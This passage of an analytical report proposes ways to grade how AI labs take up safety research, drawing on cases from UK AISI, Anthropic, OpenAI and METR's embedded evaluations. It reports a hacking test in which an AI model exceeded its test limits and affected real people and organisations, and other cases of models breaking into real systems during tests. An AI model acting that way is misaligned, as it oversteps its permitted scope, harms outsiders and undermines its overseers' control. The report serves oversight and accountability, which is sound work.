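The lower stages make little sense when an organisation produced the research itself, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings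 on 4 August 2026. Internet access had been standard in its hacking tests, but by 23 October it no longer was.

The institute's own staff made this finding, so receiving and understanding it were trivial. An index that adds up stages would still give the institute points for both. A grader who looked only for research from outside might give the institute no credit, although the institute changed a standard practice within months.

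The scale can still be applied to in-house research, because uptake means use by anyone outside the group that produced the research, which can include another team in the same organisation. For an in-house finding, the grader should ask whether it reached the people who could act on it. At a small institute, the same people may run the tests and set the rules for them. If so, reception and cognition should be marked "not applicable". At a large lab, both stages matter because research can stay with the team that did it, as OpenAI's work on emotional reliance did at first.

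Google describes several such transfers. It says a 2023 paper on the harms of algorithms informed its risk assessments before launch, and that a Google DeepMind paper on early warnings of dangerous abilities was informing decisions about training and release. These are useful leads, but a company has an interest in saying its research matters, and "informed" could mean anything from a mention in a meeting to a new rule.

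### What the ladder cannot show

The scale has no stage for an organisation that abandons something it had adopted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. He says the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, gave up the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If the grade records the highest stage ever reached, it stays the same after such a change. Grading afresh would lower it, but Anthropic would then look the same as a company that never made the commitment. Outsiders would want to know what a company learned from trying a policy and giving it up.

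The grades also wouldn't show partial coverage. Calvin's list includes a second Anthropic framework, which supplements the first and, he says, contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei defends that framework on the same grounds. A lab that tests all of its public models for a problem but none of its internal ones would get the same grade, implementation, as a lab that tests them all. The difference matters most when the finding concerns what a model might do with access to the lab's own systems.

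Finally, the ladder measures how deeply an organisation uses a finding, whether or not the finding is right. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because research had linked those heartbeats to sudden death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The hospitals that had used the earlier research most fully would have had the best grades and done the most harm. The sycophancy case is a milder example, because later work narrowed the original explanation.

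### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion could be a retreat or a reasoned rejection. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous abilities to track, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still rated "high" or worse in any category after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as medium. Its tests in early 2025 suggested that several models wrote more persuasive arguments than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the people on a Reddit debating forum.

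Research on persuasion had reached implementation, because a regular test could block a release. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, saying it did not meet the criteria of the new framework. That framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

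This could fairly be called a reasoned rejection. OpenAI published its criteria, which are sensible for a framework about catastrophes. Persuasion differs from help with a biological weapon because its harm usually builds up over many conversations and other people can argue back. OpenAI rejected the idea that persuasion belonged on a list of catastrophic risks, but it did not deny that its models were persuasive.

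But OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed the category in the same document, so nobody could check whether it had chosen the criteria first. The replacements also don't measure how persuasive a new model is before its release. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers may do, and an investigation starts after someone has misused a model. Neither would detect a model that persuades people when no customer has asked it to.

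Later evidence makes OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion off the list harder to defend. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If the best human persuaders lose to a model, the risk looks newer than it did in 2025, because anyone with access to the model has an ability that money could not previously buy. The donations also show that persuasion can be measured in behaviour as well as opinions. The study doesn't show harm on the scale that OpenAI's definition of "severe" requires, so OpenAI could accept every result and still keep its decision.

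By contrast, the contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of "harmful manipulation", with sections on elicitation and external testing. The assessment takes up about 15 pages, more than the report gives to either hacking or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Page counts are a poor measure of the quality of the tests, but they show that a competitor still thought the risk worth assessing.

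OpenAI's decision is best described as a retreat on testing, though it came with a reasoned argument about classification. That argument justifies moving persuasion out of a framework for catastrophes, but it does not explain why an existing test should no longer be able to delay a release. OpenAI could have kept the test under another heading.

This verdict applies to April 2025. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying in October 2025, but a grade for the end of 2026 would have to be based on the framework and release tests now in force. If OpenAI has brought back a persuasion test that can delay a release, it has returned to the implementation stage.

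### A record with five parts

One remedy is to replace the single grade with a record of the stage, the kind of use, the coverage, the date and the strength of the evidence. The table shows such a record for OpenAI and persuasion.

| Part of the record | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Implementation: a poor rating could block a release | Adoption: rules limit some persuasive uses |
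| Kind of use | Instrumental | Instrumental for the rules, unclear for the decision to stop tracking |
| Coverage | New models that OpenAI assessed under the framework | Political campaigning, lobbying and detected misuse, but not the model's persuasive ability |
| Date | Early 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
| Strength of evidence | Strong: OpenAI published test results | Strong for the change, weak for the motive |

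The dates show that OpenAI retreated, and the coverage shows what it gave up. Recording the kind of use separately also avoids forcing it into a stage that often doesn't fit.

A record should give the exact dates of both the evidence and the publication, because the evidence can change within weeks. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. It advised readers to use the first review, which covered the report as METR had originally received it. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but covers the models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR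 agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Splitting the grade into five parts can't correct a misleading document or reveal a secret practice. At best, the grader enters "weak evidence" or "unknown", which avoids an unjustified low grade but gives no more information about the lab. The five-part record is also harder to use than a single grade. A funder with fifty grants may want one number for each, and combining the parts would require arbitrary weights, as in the utilization index.

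### Two graders

A second person grading from the same documents, without seeing the first person's answers, would catch many careless mistakes and expose vague definitions. Suppose two people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets ten wrong at random. They will disagree on about 18, which they can recheck, and both be wrong on only about one.

The benefit disappears when the documents are misleading. If a safety report gives a false impression on ten of the 100 points, both graders will get those ten wrong in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Close agreement between two people who have read only a lab's own account shows that the account is clear, but it is little evidence that the account is complete.

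Even with written definitions, graders will sometimes disagree, as the experts who used SAGE did. Two graders could agree on every fact about OpenAI's persuasion decision and still differ over whether to call it a retreat. They should publish both judgements with their reasons, because "retreat" and "reasoned rejection" can't be meaningfully averaged.

### Evaluators with inside access

Someone inside the lab could see what the documents leave out. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues did their October review under older terms that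 let Anthropic block publication, although it made no redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside review had already found problems that companies missed. In its review of the sabotage report, METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught. Preparing for a review can also reveal missed problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the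 search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Evaluators can have access to transcripts without knowing what is in them, because there are too many to read. The first stage of the larger scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Six people, each working 2,000 hours a year and spending one minute on each transcript, would need almost 13 years to do the same. Evaluators must therefore rely on samples, the company's own searches or AI models. They could easily miss an accidental lapse in one small training run unless somebody at the lab pointed it out.

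Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, and the October agreement has since addressed part of the complaint by banning vetoes, but it does not make METR larger or give it any legal right to stay. These objections also don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and several of those findings were unwelcome to Anthropic.

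Grading uptake creates a further conflict of interest. METR develops methods for testing AI models, so a lab that uses research on testing may well be using METR's. An organisation shouldn't be the only judge of how widely others have adopted its own work. With four assessors at OpenAI, one could grade the use of another's research.

Inside access also lets graders see evidence that readers may be unable to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's October assessment, so the public had to trust METR's conclusions. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An uptake record could do the same for each stage, so readers would know whether "implementation" was based on a training log that the evaluator had read or on a manager's assurance.

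The next table compares how far the three remedies would correct each error.

| Error | Five-part record | Second grader | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation that changed nothing | Partly, under kind of use | Partly | Yes, if the author is candid |
| Rule not carried out | Only if the lapse is public | No | Often |
| Documents that flatter | Marks the evidence as weak | No | Often |
| Finding rejected for good reasons | Yes, if the reasons are public | Partly | Often |
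| Practice kept secret | Marks it as unknown | No | Yes, though readers may not see the evidence |
| Changed outlook without a citation | Partly | Partly | Partly, through interviews |
| Finding made in-house | Yes, if the lower stages can be "not applicable" | No | Yes, by tracing it between teams |
| Retreat | Yes, through dates | No | Helps to establish the motive |
| Partial coverage | Yes, if the coverage is public | No | Often |
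| Finding that proves wrong | No | No | No |

The last row would need an expert in the paper's subject. Evaluators inside a lab can establish exactly when it changed its training because of a paper, but they can't tell from that whether the paper was right. The expert would have to review the finding from time to time, and the grader would have to add the result to every record based on it. The record would then show that a lab that had stopped using a discredited method had kept up with the research, whereas the ladder alone would show only that the lab had fallen from implementation.
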